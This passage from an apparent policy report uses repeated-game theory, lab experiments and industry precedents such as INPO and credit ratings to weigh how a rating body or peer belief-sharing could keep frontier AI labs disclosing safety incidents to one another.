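They also prove a partial converse. Patient players can reach nearly every payoff that improves on the one-round equilibrium if detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, each player has a separate, independent public signal, and no signal is extremely rare relative to 1 − δ. Such rarity is the difficulty with waiting for four flags at once. The converse suits the rating body well because the body issues a separate verdict on each lab.

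Inaccurate ratings make full disclosure harder to sustain than the penalty formula implies, because detectability depends on the square of α − ε. If α − ε shrinks to a tenth of its size while ε stays the same, the penalty for a flag has to be ten times larger, but the discount rate 1 − δ has to be about a hundred times smaller. More frequent ratings don't necessarily help. If the rater publishes monthly instead of quarterly, δ is closer to 1 from one rating to the next, but each rating is based on a third as much evidence.

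Labs may not know one another's discount factors. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers equilibria whose strategies remain optimal at every sufficiently high δ. With a noisy public signal and no shared lottery, players generally can't randomise in such equilibria, except where they play a one-round equilibrium. A rule that tells each lab exactly when to disclose can therefore remain optimal in this sense, but generally not one that relies on labs to disclose with some probability. The penalty must also exceed L/(α − ε) by some margin, because at exactly that level a slightly less patient lab would conceal.

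### Missed incidents and false alarms

False flags do more harm than missed concealment. Suppose labs can appeal, and appeals overturn four out of five false flags but also one in eight correct ones. Then the false-flag rate ε falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the detection rate α falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The penalty for a flag has to rise slightly, from 2.67 to 2.90, but an honest lab's expected loss from false flags falls from 0.13 to 0.03 a quarter. Even the rule that any flag can stop all disclosure becomes tolerable, as its best average payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.88 and the minimum δ falls from 0.88 to 0.77.

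A rater with a small budget could examine fewer labs more thoroughly. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits are close to the best use of limited information when the group is large. If the rater examines each lab with probability 0.25 and never makes a mistake about those it examines, α is 0.25 and ε is 0. The threat of a general stop then sustains full disclosure if δ is at least 0.89. The first rater required almost the same patience, but each lab now gets 1 instead of 0.42 because the labs never have to carry out the threat.

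An audit with no false alarms would be hard to achieve, though, because the auditor would have to establish both that an incident happened and that the lab knew about it. Logs of a model's actions can show whether the incident happened, but whether the lab knew depends on who read an alert and how they interpreted it. A rater that saw only the models' logs could easily have mistaken OpenAI's internal confusion before the Hugging Face breach for concealment. It would also need staff messages and incident tickets, which labs may be much less willing to share.

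## Can labs sustain full disclosure by sharing beliefs about one another?

Labs can watch each other even if they won't show an outside rater their staff messages. They hire each other's engineers, rent computers from the same suppliers and may find traces of a rival's agents in their own server logs. Naghizadeh and Liu describe how suspicion arises in cybersecurity groups. Members may start to gather information about another member if a business partner reveals a breach that the member never reported, or if the member's representatives keep missing meetings.

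By the end of each quarter, every lab has an opinion of every other lab. In the model, Lab A either flags or clears Lab C, and α and ε now describe how accurately one lab judges another. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that these opinions are independent. Four labs hold twelve opinions in total, and each stays private unless the lab that holds it shares it.

### Why private suspicion is not enough

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05 again, if Lab C conceals an incident, the chance that all three rivals flag it is 0.8³, or 51%. There is a 48% chance that some flag it while others clear it, in which case the labs that ought to respond together disagree about whether anything happened.

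A more basic problem is that no lab has a reason to act on its own flag. Suppose the labs agree that each will disclose until it flags another lab and then stop. At the end of the first quarter, Lab A flags Lab C. If A believes that everyone is following the rule, it must conclude that the flag is a false alarm. Because the labs' signals are independent, A also learns nothing from the flag about what the others saw, so it doesn't change its expectations of what they will do. If disclosing was A's best choice before, it still is, and A ignores the flag. The other labs reason the same way, so any lab can conceal incidents without being punished.

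A published rating avoids this because A knows that B and D have seen the same flag and will respond to it. Kandori's *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2001) attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. Mailath and Morris's *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* examines how coordination can fail even when players' signals are nearly public.

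*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) describes the same problem in cartels, where firms have agreed on a price but can't see what their rivals actually charge. A firm with low sales may suspect a rival of secretly undercutting it, though it may just have had a bad month, while firms with normal sales don't suspect anyone.

Players can in theory cooperate without talking, since Sugaya proved a folk theorem for very general games with private monitoring and no communication. In proofs of this kind, players send messages through their actions. For labs, that would mean communicating a suspicion through a pattern of disclosing and concealing incidents, which is hard to imagine when the incidents are dangerous. Naghizadeh and Liu rely on an older theorem that allows announcements, partly because Sugaya's conditions on the signals are more restrictive.

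Sugaya's theorem also concerns players who are as patient as necessary. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, hold patience fixed and derive a limit on what players can achieve without communicating. In any equilibrium without communication, the average gain from switching permanently to one action can't exceed a certain amount, which is small when monitoring is poor. A lab that switched to permanent concealment would gain 2 in every period in which it would otherwise have disclosed. If the average gain couldn't exceed 0.5, labs could disclose at most 25% of the time. Awaya and Krishna prove that players can exceed this limit by communicating when their signals are noisy but remain strongly correlated as long as everyone cooperates.

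### Putting suspicions on record

Matsushima and Kandori and, in the same year, Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, let the players announce what they have seen. Applied to labs, each quarter has four steps:

1. Each lab chooses whether to disclose everything.
2. Each lab privately flags or clears every other lab.
3. All labs announce their flags at the same time.
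4. The labs adjust their future behaviour according to the announcements.

In the last step, a lab ignores its private opinion and responds only to the announcements all labs have heard. These announcements therefore serve the same purpose as a published rating. If two labs flag C and one clears it, all four labs know this and can apply the same rule.

Economists call such announcements cheap talk, because they take no effort to make and nobody can verify them. Naghizadeh and Liu make honesty a best reply by ensuring that a lab's announcement never affects its own payoff. It is only a weak best reply, because the lab would do just as well by lying.

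With four labs, the penance from the earlier sections, a quarter in which only the offender discloses, has this property. It leaves the innocent labs as well off as before, so Lab A doesn't care whether its announcement triggers the penance. A fund that fines C and divides the money among A, B and D lacks this property, because A would profit from C's fine. The fund would have to base each of the three labs' payments on what the other two announced. A's announcement could then cost C money without bringing A any.

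The theorem needs more than two labs because of this way of dividing a fine. The fund pays A a share of C's fine based only on B's report, and with two labs there is no third lab to make that report. Compte found that two players can almost always still approximate an efficient outcome, but he did not prove a folk theorem for them like the one he proved for three or more.

The theorem of Matsushima and Kandori, as Naghizadeh and Liu apply it, has three conditions on what the labs can observe. The first (C1) concerns the harshest punishment, in which all labs conceal. If a lab deviates during the punishment, either the others must be able to notice or the lab must not gain from deviating. The second (C2) requires that, for any two labs, the remaining labs can detect statistically when either one departs from the agreed behaviour. The third (C3) requires that the remaining labs can also tell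 which of the two departed.

With three labs, C2 and C3 require lab A to distinguish concealment by B from concealment by C on its own. It can do so because it has a separate signal about each, just like a rater that judges two labs. But if A lies, there is no fourth lab to contradict it.

Naghizadeh and Liu prove that their model meets all three conditions. For each suspect, they pick one announcement at random from the labs not under suspicion. Taken together, these announcements have the same probabilities as a rater's verdicts, so nearly the same algebra works for both. Labs that are patient enough can therefore get as close as they like to the payoff of 1 from full disclosure, just as they can with a rater.

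### How much do three opinions add?

The proof throws away all but one opinion about each suspect. Labs could instead use all three and punish a lab only when at least two of its rivals flag it. The pooled rates are then

detection: 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

false alarms: 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.007.

Using three mediocre observers instead of one lowers the smallest effective penalty, L/(α − ε), from 2.67 to 2.25. It also reduces how often an honest lab can expect a false verdict, from once in five years to about once in 34 years.

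Pooling improves the rates only to the extent that the labs form their opinions independently. If all three rely on the same newspaper article, they are right or wrong together, and the pooled rates go back to 0.8 and 0.05. If they rely on a common source half the time, the rates are 0.848 and 0.029. In 2026, outsiders often followed one another's leads in their searches, and labs that read the same reports would probably be no more independent.

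Labs also see less of each other than a rater with access to internal records could. If each peer's detection rate is only 0.6, a majority catches 0.648 of concealments, compared with 0.8 for the rater in the running example, so the penalty has to rise to 3.12. The peers' pooled false-alarm rate is still 0.007, however, so an honest lab loses about 0.02 a quarter to false verdicts, compared with 0.13 under the rater.

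Majority voting fails for incidents that leave almost no trace outside the lab. If each peer has a one in ten chance of noticing, a majority notices only 2.8% of the time, and the penalty needed to deter concealment is 96, or 48 times what a lab loses by disclosing. Punishing a lab whenever any one peer reports a concealment would catch 27% of concealments, but it would also punish an honest lab in 14% of quarters.

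Access therefore matters most for these incidents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that outside evaluators miss more problems when their access is restricted. A rater that sees only what rival labs see is also an outside evaluator with restricted access, and three independent peers would do better.

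### When accusing a rival pays

All these figures assume that labs announce what they really think. Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge that their framework leaves out a firm's incentive to misreport its beliefs about a rival. This is a serious omission for AI labs, because labs in the model are exactly indifferent between honesty and lying, so even a small reward for lying would make it the better choice.

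Suppose Lab A has seen nothing suspicious but accuses the honest Lab C anyway. If A had told the truth, C would be condemned only if both B and D made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.25%. After A's accusation, one mistake is enough, and the probability rises to 9.75%. If C's condemnation would bring A customers worth 10, the lie is worth 0.95 on average, nearly as much as a whole quarter of full disclosure. If B also accuses C falsely, A and B can condemn C whenever they like.

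Careful handling of the fines can't prevent this, because customers aren't bound by the labs' rules about who may profit. Labs could keep the announcements confidential, but then customers, insurers and governments could not penalize a lab that really had concealed something, and the labs would have to do all the punishing themselves.

Another remedy is to fine a lab whose accusation no other lab supports, but this mostly punishes honest labs. When every lab discloses, every flag is a false alarm, and a lab that reports one in good faith has a 90% chance of being the only one to do so, so it would soon stop reporting them.

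Honesty can become strictly better than lying if the labs' signals are correlated. Suppose that when A wrongly flags C, there is a 60% chance that B has done so too. The labs could give A a small reward whenever its announcement about C matches B's. If A sees a flag, it matches B 60% of the time by announcing the flag and 40% of the time by hiding it. If A sees nothing, it matches B about 98% of the time by saying so. In both cases, A is more likely to earn the reward by telling the truth. However, correlation also makes the pooled opinions less accurate, and A and B could match every time by agreeing to always clear C.

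Awaya and Krishna (2016) use correlation differently, in a model of two firms that fix prices and tell each other their sales. While both keep to the agreed price, their sales are closely correlated, so each firm can check the other's report against its own sales. A firm that secretly cuts its price weakens this correlation and finds it harder to guess what its rival will report, so it can't easily invent a figure that matches. The reports therefore help the firms detect cheating even though neither firm can verify them.

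Sharing beliefs probably would not work for incident reports. A lab that conceals its own incident still receives all its rivals' reports, so it knows at least as much as they do and should easily be able to match their answers. Awaya and Krishna give an example in which communication does not help, because cheating makes the players' signals more correlated.

Some evidence suggests that real rivals can report to one another truthfully. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, derive conditions under which firms honestly report their own sales and then pay each other based on the reports. This arrangement fits the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels well. But the payments gave those firms a reason to be honest, and they reported on themselves, whereas labs that share beliefs would be reporting on competitors.

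### When silence pays

Labs may also say too little. Compte points out that a player doesn't want to trigger a sanction that would hurt it too. If any verdict against a lab can stop all disclosure, pooling opinions would in theory raise the labs' best average payoff from 0.42 under the rater to 0.93. But a lab that has flagged C has an incentive to hide it. Its announcement matters only if exactly one of the other two observers has also flagged C, and then it ends disclosure that benefits the lab itself. Every lab therefore stays silent, and concealment goes unpunished. A rater with no stake in the labs' reports doesn't have this incentive to stay silent.

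With six labs, the penance stops working for the same reason: it hurts the innocent labs too. Belief-sharing therefore requires punishments that leave the accuser neither better nor worse off, a stricter requirement than the rater imposes.

Two labs could also agree never to accuse each other. Suppose A always clears C. Both B and D must then accuse C to condemn it, so the chance of catching C if it conceals an incident falls from 0.896 to 0.64. With a fine of 2.25, concealment costs C an extra 1.43 on average but saves it 2. C therefore gains from the pact, and so does A if C protects it in return. A and C would still want to learn from each other's incidents, so they would naturally share them in private and hide them from B and D. This is plausible for two labs with a close commercial relationship. A fine of 3.14 would deter this pair, but no fine is high enough if all four labs join the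 pact.

Compte suggests that players can lose less from deterring cheats by delaying their announcements and revealing several periods' observations together. But if lab B suspects in January that lab C is hiding a dangerous fault and waits until December to say so, everyone else is exposed to the fault in the meantime.

### Evidence that rivals cannot check

An accusation also has to be believed. If the labs think there is a 10% chance that C has concealed an incident, an honest peer's flag raises their estimate to 64%, as the rater's flag did. But if they think A would accuse C half the time even after seeing no sign of an incident, A's accusation raises it only to 16%.

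*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines a similar loss of trust. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system that warns of danger from AI. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that is shown evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down. A lab that selects evidence to make its warning look more severe can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

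The model also has an outcome in which even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action, because each lab fears losing its position in the race and requires too high a level of risk before it acts. These warnings concern a shared danger, whereas labs sharing beliefs about one another would be reporting on a rival's conduct. An accusation is probably harder to believe, since the accuser gains more directly if the accused lab suffers.

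If credibility requires evidence that others can nearly verify, belief-sharing will work best for incidents that leave public traces. For example, anyone could check the scanning records in which Transluce found OpenAI's agents. When an incident stays inside a lab, the only evidence may be a rumour from a former employee, which is much harder to verify.

Labs could open their records to each other instead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, since restraint depends on quick detection. A lab might hesitate to go first because its records could expose trade secrets. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows how to remove that risk in principle. Each player commits to a device, such as a computer program, that discloses that player's information only to players who have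 made the matching commitment. The others punish anyone who refuses and share no information with them. This can sustain efficient outcomes without a mediator, even in a single round.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. A lab whose logs would reveal its research progress is in a similar position. It could open its logs on condition that its rivals open theirs and commit not to speed up in response. But in this model, disclosure can't be false or leave out anything a player has committed to show. The scheme would fail if a lab could delete one incident from its log, and nobody can yet rule that out. DiGiovanni and Clifton also say that current systems lack the abilities their model requires.

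### Rater against peers

The rater can also keep incident reports secret from rival labs. Ding adds a confidential channel to his model of safety warnings that reaches defenders but not the rival lab. In his numerical example, the rival speeds up after 61% of public warnings without this channel and only 8% with it. If the rival sped up more often than 8% of the time, advanced labs would send all their warnings confidentially, and public warnings would then give the rival no reason to speed up. A rating body could receive incident reports through a similar channel. Belief-sharing can't offer the same protection because the labs that examine the evidence are the ones that would exploit it.

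Naghizadeh and Liu leave the combination of rater and peers to future work, though they note that using private opinions alongside public ratings may reduce the patience required. In one such combination, the rater would investigate a lab only after at least one peer had flagged it. With peers at α = 0.6 and a rater at 0.8, all with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and independent errors, this catches 75% of concealments and wrongly condemns an honest lab only 0.7% of the time. The rater would investigate an honest lab in only one of every seven quarters. False accusations would also do less harm, because the investigation would usually clear the accused lab. But if the peers stayed silent, the rater would never investigate anyone.

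The table compares the two methods used separately, with L = 2. Each observer has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 unless the table gives another value.

| | Rating body | Three peers, deciding by majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Internal records, if labs allow access | Mostly traces outside the lab |
| **Detection rate** | 0.8 | 0.896 if independent; 0.8 if all use one source; 0.648 if each peer's rate is 0.6 |
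| **False verdicts on an honest lab** | One in 5 years | One in 34 years if independent; one in 5 years if all use one source |
| **Smallest effective penalty** | 2.67 | 2.25 if independent; 3.12 if each peer's rate is 0.6 |
| **Fewest labs for the folk theorem** | Two | Three |
| **Why the verdicts should be honest** | The model assumes an independent rater | No lab's announcement affects its own payoff |
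| **Main dangers** | Poor access, or a rater that is not independent | False accusations and pacts of silence |
| **Who sees the evidence** | The rater | Competitors |

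## What do people do in experiments with public and private monitoring?

In theory, patient labs could sustain almost any level of disclosure, from none to full, with either a rater or shared beliefs. To see what people do in practice, economists have paid participants, usually students, to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Participants choose whether to cooperate or defect, which for a lab correspond to disclosing or concealing an incident.

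An experiment can't go on forever, so after each round the computer continues the game with a fixed probability. A continuation probability of 0.9 gives participants the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ends, each participant starts another with a new partner. To make monitoring imperfect, the computer sometimes reports the wrong action. An error rate of 0.1 means α is 0.9 and ε is 0.1.

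### When people cooperate

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments in which participants saw each other's actions perfectly. People were more likely to cooperate when an equilibrium supported it, but even then they often didn't. Cooperation was common only when it was the better choice even for someone seriously unsure what their partner would do. When no equilibrium supported cooperation, it fell to low levels as participants gained experience, a result Dal Bó and Fréchette had also found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011).

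The two-lab table from the start shows how much doubt labs could tolerate. Suppose Lab B either follows the grim trigger or always conceals. If Lab A follows the grim trigger, it loses 2 immediately and gains δ/(1 − δ) later, but only if B also follows it. At δ = 0.9 the later gain is 9, so A should disclose if it thinks the chance that B follows the grim trigger is at least 22%. At δ = 0.7 the chance must be at least 86%, even though 0.7 is above the two-thirds threshold for an equilibrium.

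With four labs, A's three rivals must all be cooperative. If A treats their chances of cooperating as independent, it must believe each is at least 61% likely to cooperate when δ = 0.9. So labs that are patient enough in theory may still not start disclosing.

### A common signal or private ones

The most direct comparison of monitoring is *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2019. Its 206 participants at New York University played games that had a 0.9 probability of continuing after each round. On average, two cooperators earned 42.2 points each and two defectors 19.8. If only one player cooperated, the cooperator earned 11.8 and the defector 50.2.

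One group saw their partners' actions without error. The other two groups saw signals of those actions that were wrong 10% of the time. Both partners saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the other's action. The table gives results from the last four games of each session.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the first round** | 65% | 73% | 61% |
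| **Cooperation in all rounds** | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| **Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a good signal** | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| **Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal** | 41% | 55% | 47% |

Cooperation was highest with public signals, but the 12-point gap between public and private monitoring over all rounds was not statistically significant. More surprisingly, cooperation was as high under private monitoring as under perfect monitoring. About half of the participants defected after one bad private signal, so defectors did face a threat of retaliation, even though in theory players who expect cooperation should ignore such a signal.

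This is weak evidence in favour of a rater and somewhat encouraging for labs that have only their own suspicions. But the payoffs favoured cooperation much more than those in the running example. A participant who defected against a cooperator gained 8 points, and mutual cooperation was worth 22.4 points more than mutual defection. In the running example, concealing saves a lab 2, and full disclosure is worth only 1 more than silence.

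The main advantage of a rating is that several labs can respond to a flag together. Experiments with pairs also leave this out, because only one player needs to respond.

Private monitoring appears to work less well in larger groups. Aoyagi and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Duffy and Ochs with groups of 6 and 14, in which each participant met a different group member every round and saw only what that partner did. Cooperation broke down even where an equilibrium could have supported it, and later experiments sustained it only in very small groups. Four labs might be few enough, but these participants met in pairs, whereas a lab's disclosure helps all its rivals at once.

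### How people react to one bad signal

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied how quickly people punish a defection that may be an accident. Their 384 participants at Harvard played repeated games that continued after each round with probability 7/8. A participant who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The computer randomly changed some actions to the opposite one, and the partner saw only the changed action.

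When the benefit is 3, the payoffs before errors are the same as in the two-lab table. The results below are from the last four games of each session.

| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
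| 4 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 8 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 8 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

The article gives both figures in the first row, one in its text and the other in a table. In that version of the game, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and it was also the most common strategy and earned the most. This result is discouraging if real labs' payoffs resemble the invented ones and labs can punish only by withholding their own reports. But a modest increase in the value of rivals' reports could make a considerable difference, since cooperation rose from 32% to 49% when the benefit rose from 3 to 4.

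People were more lenient when errors were possible. With a benefit of 8, 42% kept cooperating after a first defection when errors were impossible, compared with 66% or 77% when they were possible. Many participants said they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

Labs would probably treat a first flag the same way, which would protect honest labs from false alarms but weaken the deterrent. With the rater used earlier, a flag has to reduce a lab's payoff by 2.67 on average. If the other labs let 63% of flags pass, as participants did with a benefit of 4, each flag they punish has to reduce it by 2.67/0.37, or 7.2.

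Players can also exploit leniency. Many participants punished only after two defections in a row, and Fudenberg and colleagues show that a player can take advantage of this by defecting every other round. A lab could similarly hide its incidents every other quarter. A rater could make this harder by publishing each lab's record over several years, because with α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05 it would flag such a lab in about 42% of quarters and an honest one in 5%.

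People's reactions also depend on how reliable the signal is. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, participants received private signals that were correct either 90% or 60% of the time. With the more accurate signals, they cooperated more and their behaviour depended more on whether a signal was good or bad. Labs may therefore pay less attention to an inaccurate rater's flags, which would already carry less information.

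In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested what happens when some signals amount to proof. They recruited 144 participants at the University of Konstanz and used a continuation probability of 0.8 and an error rate of 0.2. On average, partners earned 26 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 8 and the defector 34. Partners could chat for two minutes before each game.

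All signals were public. In one version, the two signals always matched if both partners had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. In the other version, the signals were independent, so a mismatch didn't prove a defection. When the signals indicated that only the partner had defected, 33% of cooperators continued to cooperate in the first version, compared with 79% in the second.

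Proof made people harsher but didn't increase overall cooperation, which was 78% with proof and 79% without it in the last three games. Cooperation also declined faster over a game with proof, because some people still defected and their partners rarely forgave them. In theory, only the version with proof had a cooperative equilibrium, but the difference was narrow, since the version without proof would have had one at a continuation probability of 0.81. For labs, this suggests that a rater who published evidence with each flag would get a stronger response, but not necessarily more disclosure.

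### Do messages help, and are they true?

A flagged lab will often say that it disclosed everything and that the rater is wrong. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) studied similar claims in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, with 312 participants at the University of Nottingham. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, and each chosen action had a 1/8 chance of being changed by error. Cooperating gave the partner either 1.5 or 2 times what it cost the cooperator. In half the sessions, participants sent a message with each action saying which one they had chosen. The partner saw the message and the action that took effect.

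At the higher ratio, messages raised overall cooperation from 33% to 44%. At the lower ratio, which the running example uses, cooperation was 25% without messages and 21% with them, not a significant difference. First-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28%, but this was only marginally significant. Arechar and colleagues suggest that messages help when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate and may otherwise make them more suspicious.

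Participants were honest in 78% of messages at the higher ratio and 68% at the lower. But more than nine in ten lied at least once, nearly always by claiming to have cooperated when they had defected. When a participant's action came out as a defection and they claimed to have cooperated, the claim was true only 24% of the time at the higher ratio and 8% at the lower.

These excuses still made forgiveness more likely, at least the first time. At the higher ratio, when the partner had cooperated in the previous round, participants forgave 52% of defections that came with an excuse and 29% of those the partner admitted. After two excuses in a row, they forgave only 16%. Labs should therefore be wary of a flagged rival's denial unless it comes with evidence.

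The experiment also shows that cooperation rates can differ widely in the same game. Without messages, the game with the higher ratio is the same as the Harvard game with a benefit of 4, but first-round cooperation was 75% at Harvard and 47% in Nottingham. Another team replicated the Harvard results almost exactly at Caltech, so Arechar and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in the participants or in how long the games lasted. Comparisons within a study are therefore a more reliable guide for labs than the rates themselves.

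The closest test of belief-sharing is Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, a 2018 working paper published in a journal in 2024. The experiment had 458 participants at Konstanz, a continuation probability of 0.8 and an error rate of 0.1. Each player earned 27 points if both cooperated and 19 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 3 and the defector 35. Under each of the three kinds of monitoring, some pairs could not chat, some could chat before the first round, and some before every round.

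Without chat, the kind of monitoring made no difference to cooperation. Fewer than half of participants cooperated in the first round of the last three games, compared with more than nine in ten when they could chat. One conversation was nearly enough to sustain cooperation when partners could see each other's actions. When signals were noisy, cooperation after one conversation fell over eleven rounds by 31 percentage points with public signals and 35 with private ones. If partners could chat before every round, it fell by 8 points with public signals and by less than 1 with private ones.

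Labs would therefore still benefit from talking to each other even if they had a rating body. Even when participants saw the same public signals, they did better if they could keep discussing them. The chance to renegotiate punishments didn't undermine cooperation. People were more forgiving when they could talk every round, but they also cooperated more. Dvorak and Fehrler note that earlier experiments on this question had mixed results.

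Under private monitoring, many participants truthfully told their partners what signal they had received. This is encouraging for belief-sharing, but participants were reporting bad signals to the partner those signals concerned. There was no third player to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether rivals would be honest when a false accusation could win them customers.

### From students to labs

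Students in these experiments earned the equivalent of about $20 to $35 for a session of roughly an hour and a half, and those at Harvard took an average of 1.3 seconds per decision. A lab deciding whether to disclose a serious incident may have billions of dollars at stake. It will also consult lawyers, who could well stop it from making the kinds of promises and apologies that participants typed freely.

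Participants also knew the payoffs and error rates, which were the same for both partners. Labs have to guess how much disclosure will hurt them and how likely they are to be caught, and disclosure hurts some labs more than others. The experiments' error rates are also too low for incidents that leave no trace outside a lab. Even with an error rate of 0.2, observers detect 80% of defections, but they might detect 10% or fewer of these incidents.

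Unlike the students, labs know who their rivals are and can investigate a suspicion before acting on it. They could also agree on fines or ask a government to impose them, while the students could punish a partner only by defecting.

Perhaps the most important difference between participants and frontier labs is experience. Participants played many games and learned from their mistakes, and researchers usually report results from the last few. Frontier labs are still in their first game and may not get another. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment with private signals and a single chat before each game, an estimated 37% of participants always defected in the first three games, but only 2% did in the last three.

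## What happened when other industries relied on raters or on peers?

Frontier labs have little experience disclosing failures to one another, but companies in some other industries have worked under raters or monitored one another for decades. In most of these arrangements, the raters or peers judge how well a company performs, whereas the rater in Naghizadeh and Liu's game judges whether a company is hiding anything.

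| Arrangement | Who observes | Who learns the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades for American nuclear plants | An industry institute, with experts from other operators | The operator and the rest of the industry | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, sometimes a shutdown |
| Credit ratings | Agencies that borrowers usually pay | Everyone | Investors demand more interest |
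| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Auditors that the plant hires | The plant and the state regulator | A warning, a fine or closure |
| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Each company assesses itself | The trade association | At first, only embarrassment and offers of help |
| Automated Indicator Sharing (cyber threats) | Nobody checks what a participant withholds | Nobody | Nothing |
| Confidential aviation reporting | Whoever saw the event | NASA | Some legal protection for the person reporting |

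### Nuclear plants and their private grades

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants. Its teams include experts from other operators, so INPO is partly a rating body and partly a system of peers. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO reviewed every American reactor about every two years, and some 13,000 experts had taken part. The industry helps develop the standards but INPO decides, according to slides from the think tank CSIS.

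The public doesn't see the grades, but they still matter to the companies. Chief executives receive the criticism in person. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from the industry and insurance rates among the reasons it works. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board, and the CSIS slides mention changes of leadership and shutdowns. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO also twice gave its own assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

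A rating body for AI labs could also share its verdicts only within the industry, and the monitoring would still be public in the model's sense. But customers wouldn't see the verdicts, so someone else would have to penalize a lab that received a bad one.

Insurance gives nuclear operators one reason to belong to INPO. The commentator Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and operators also have money at stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers.

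INPO also has few members (27, according to an undated document from the federal regulator, the NRC), and they expect to deal with each other for a long time because reactors run for decades. Even so, according to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. Labs that expect their race to be over in three years may not have time to establish a similar body's authority.

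A low INPO grade is easier to act on than a flag for concealment. Some plants are always run better than others, so a low grade is informative even when every operator is honest, while a flag would then be a false alarm. A rater could avoid this problem by grading how well each lab records and investigates its incidents, which would vary even among honest labs, but a lab with excellent procedures could still hide its worst failure.

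It is unclear how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place calls the industry's improvement over 40 years remarkable, though he gives the utilities most of the credit. INPO covered every plant, so there was no comparison group, and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's history does show that companies can sustain a demanding grading system for decades, but INPO has always worked alongside a regulator. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

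### When the rated company pays the rater

The rater in Naghizadeh and Liu's model makes only honest mistakes, but a credit rating agency has a reason to rate bonds too highly, because the company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how rating agencies' business interests affect their ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors.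 The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Griffin and Tang's result is the more worrying one for AI. It suggests that giving a rater better access to a lab's records may not be enough, because a rater can reach an accurate judgement internally and still publish a less accurate one. Reputation isn't a reliable safeguard either. Duflo and colleagues accept that raters should have more reason to protect their reputations when there are few of them, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States didn't keep reporting reliably honest without oversight.

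Plants fund INPO too, apparently without the same result. One likely reason is that a utility can't switch to a more lenient institute. Another is that the other members would share the damage if INPO overlooked a dangerous plant. The ability to choose the rater may therefore matter more than who pays.

### The Gujarat experiment

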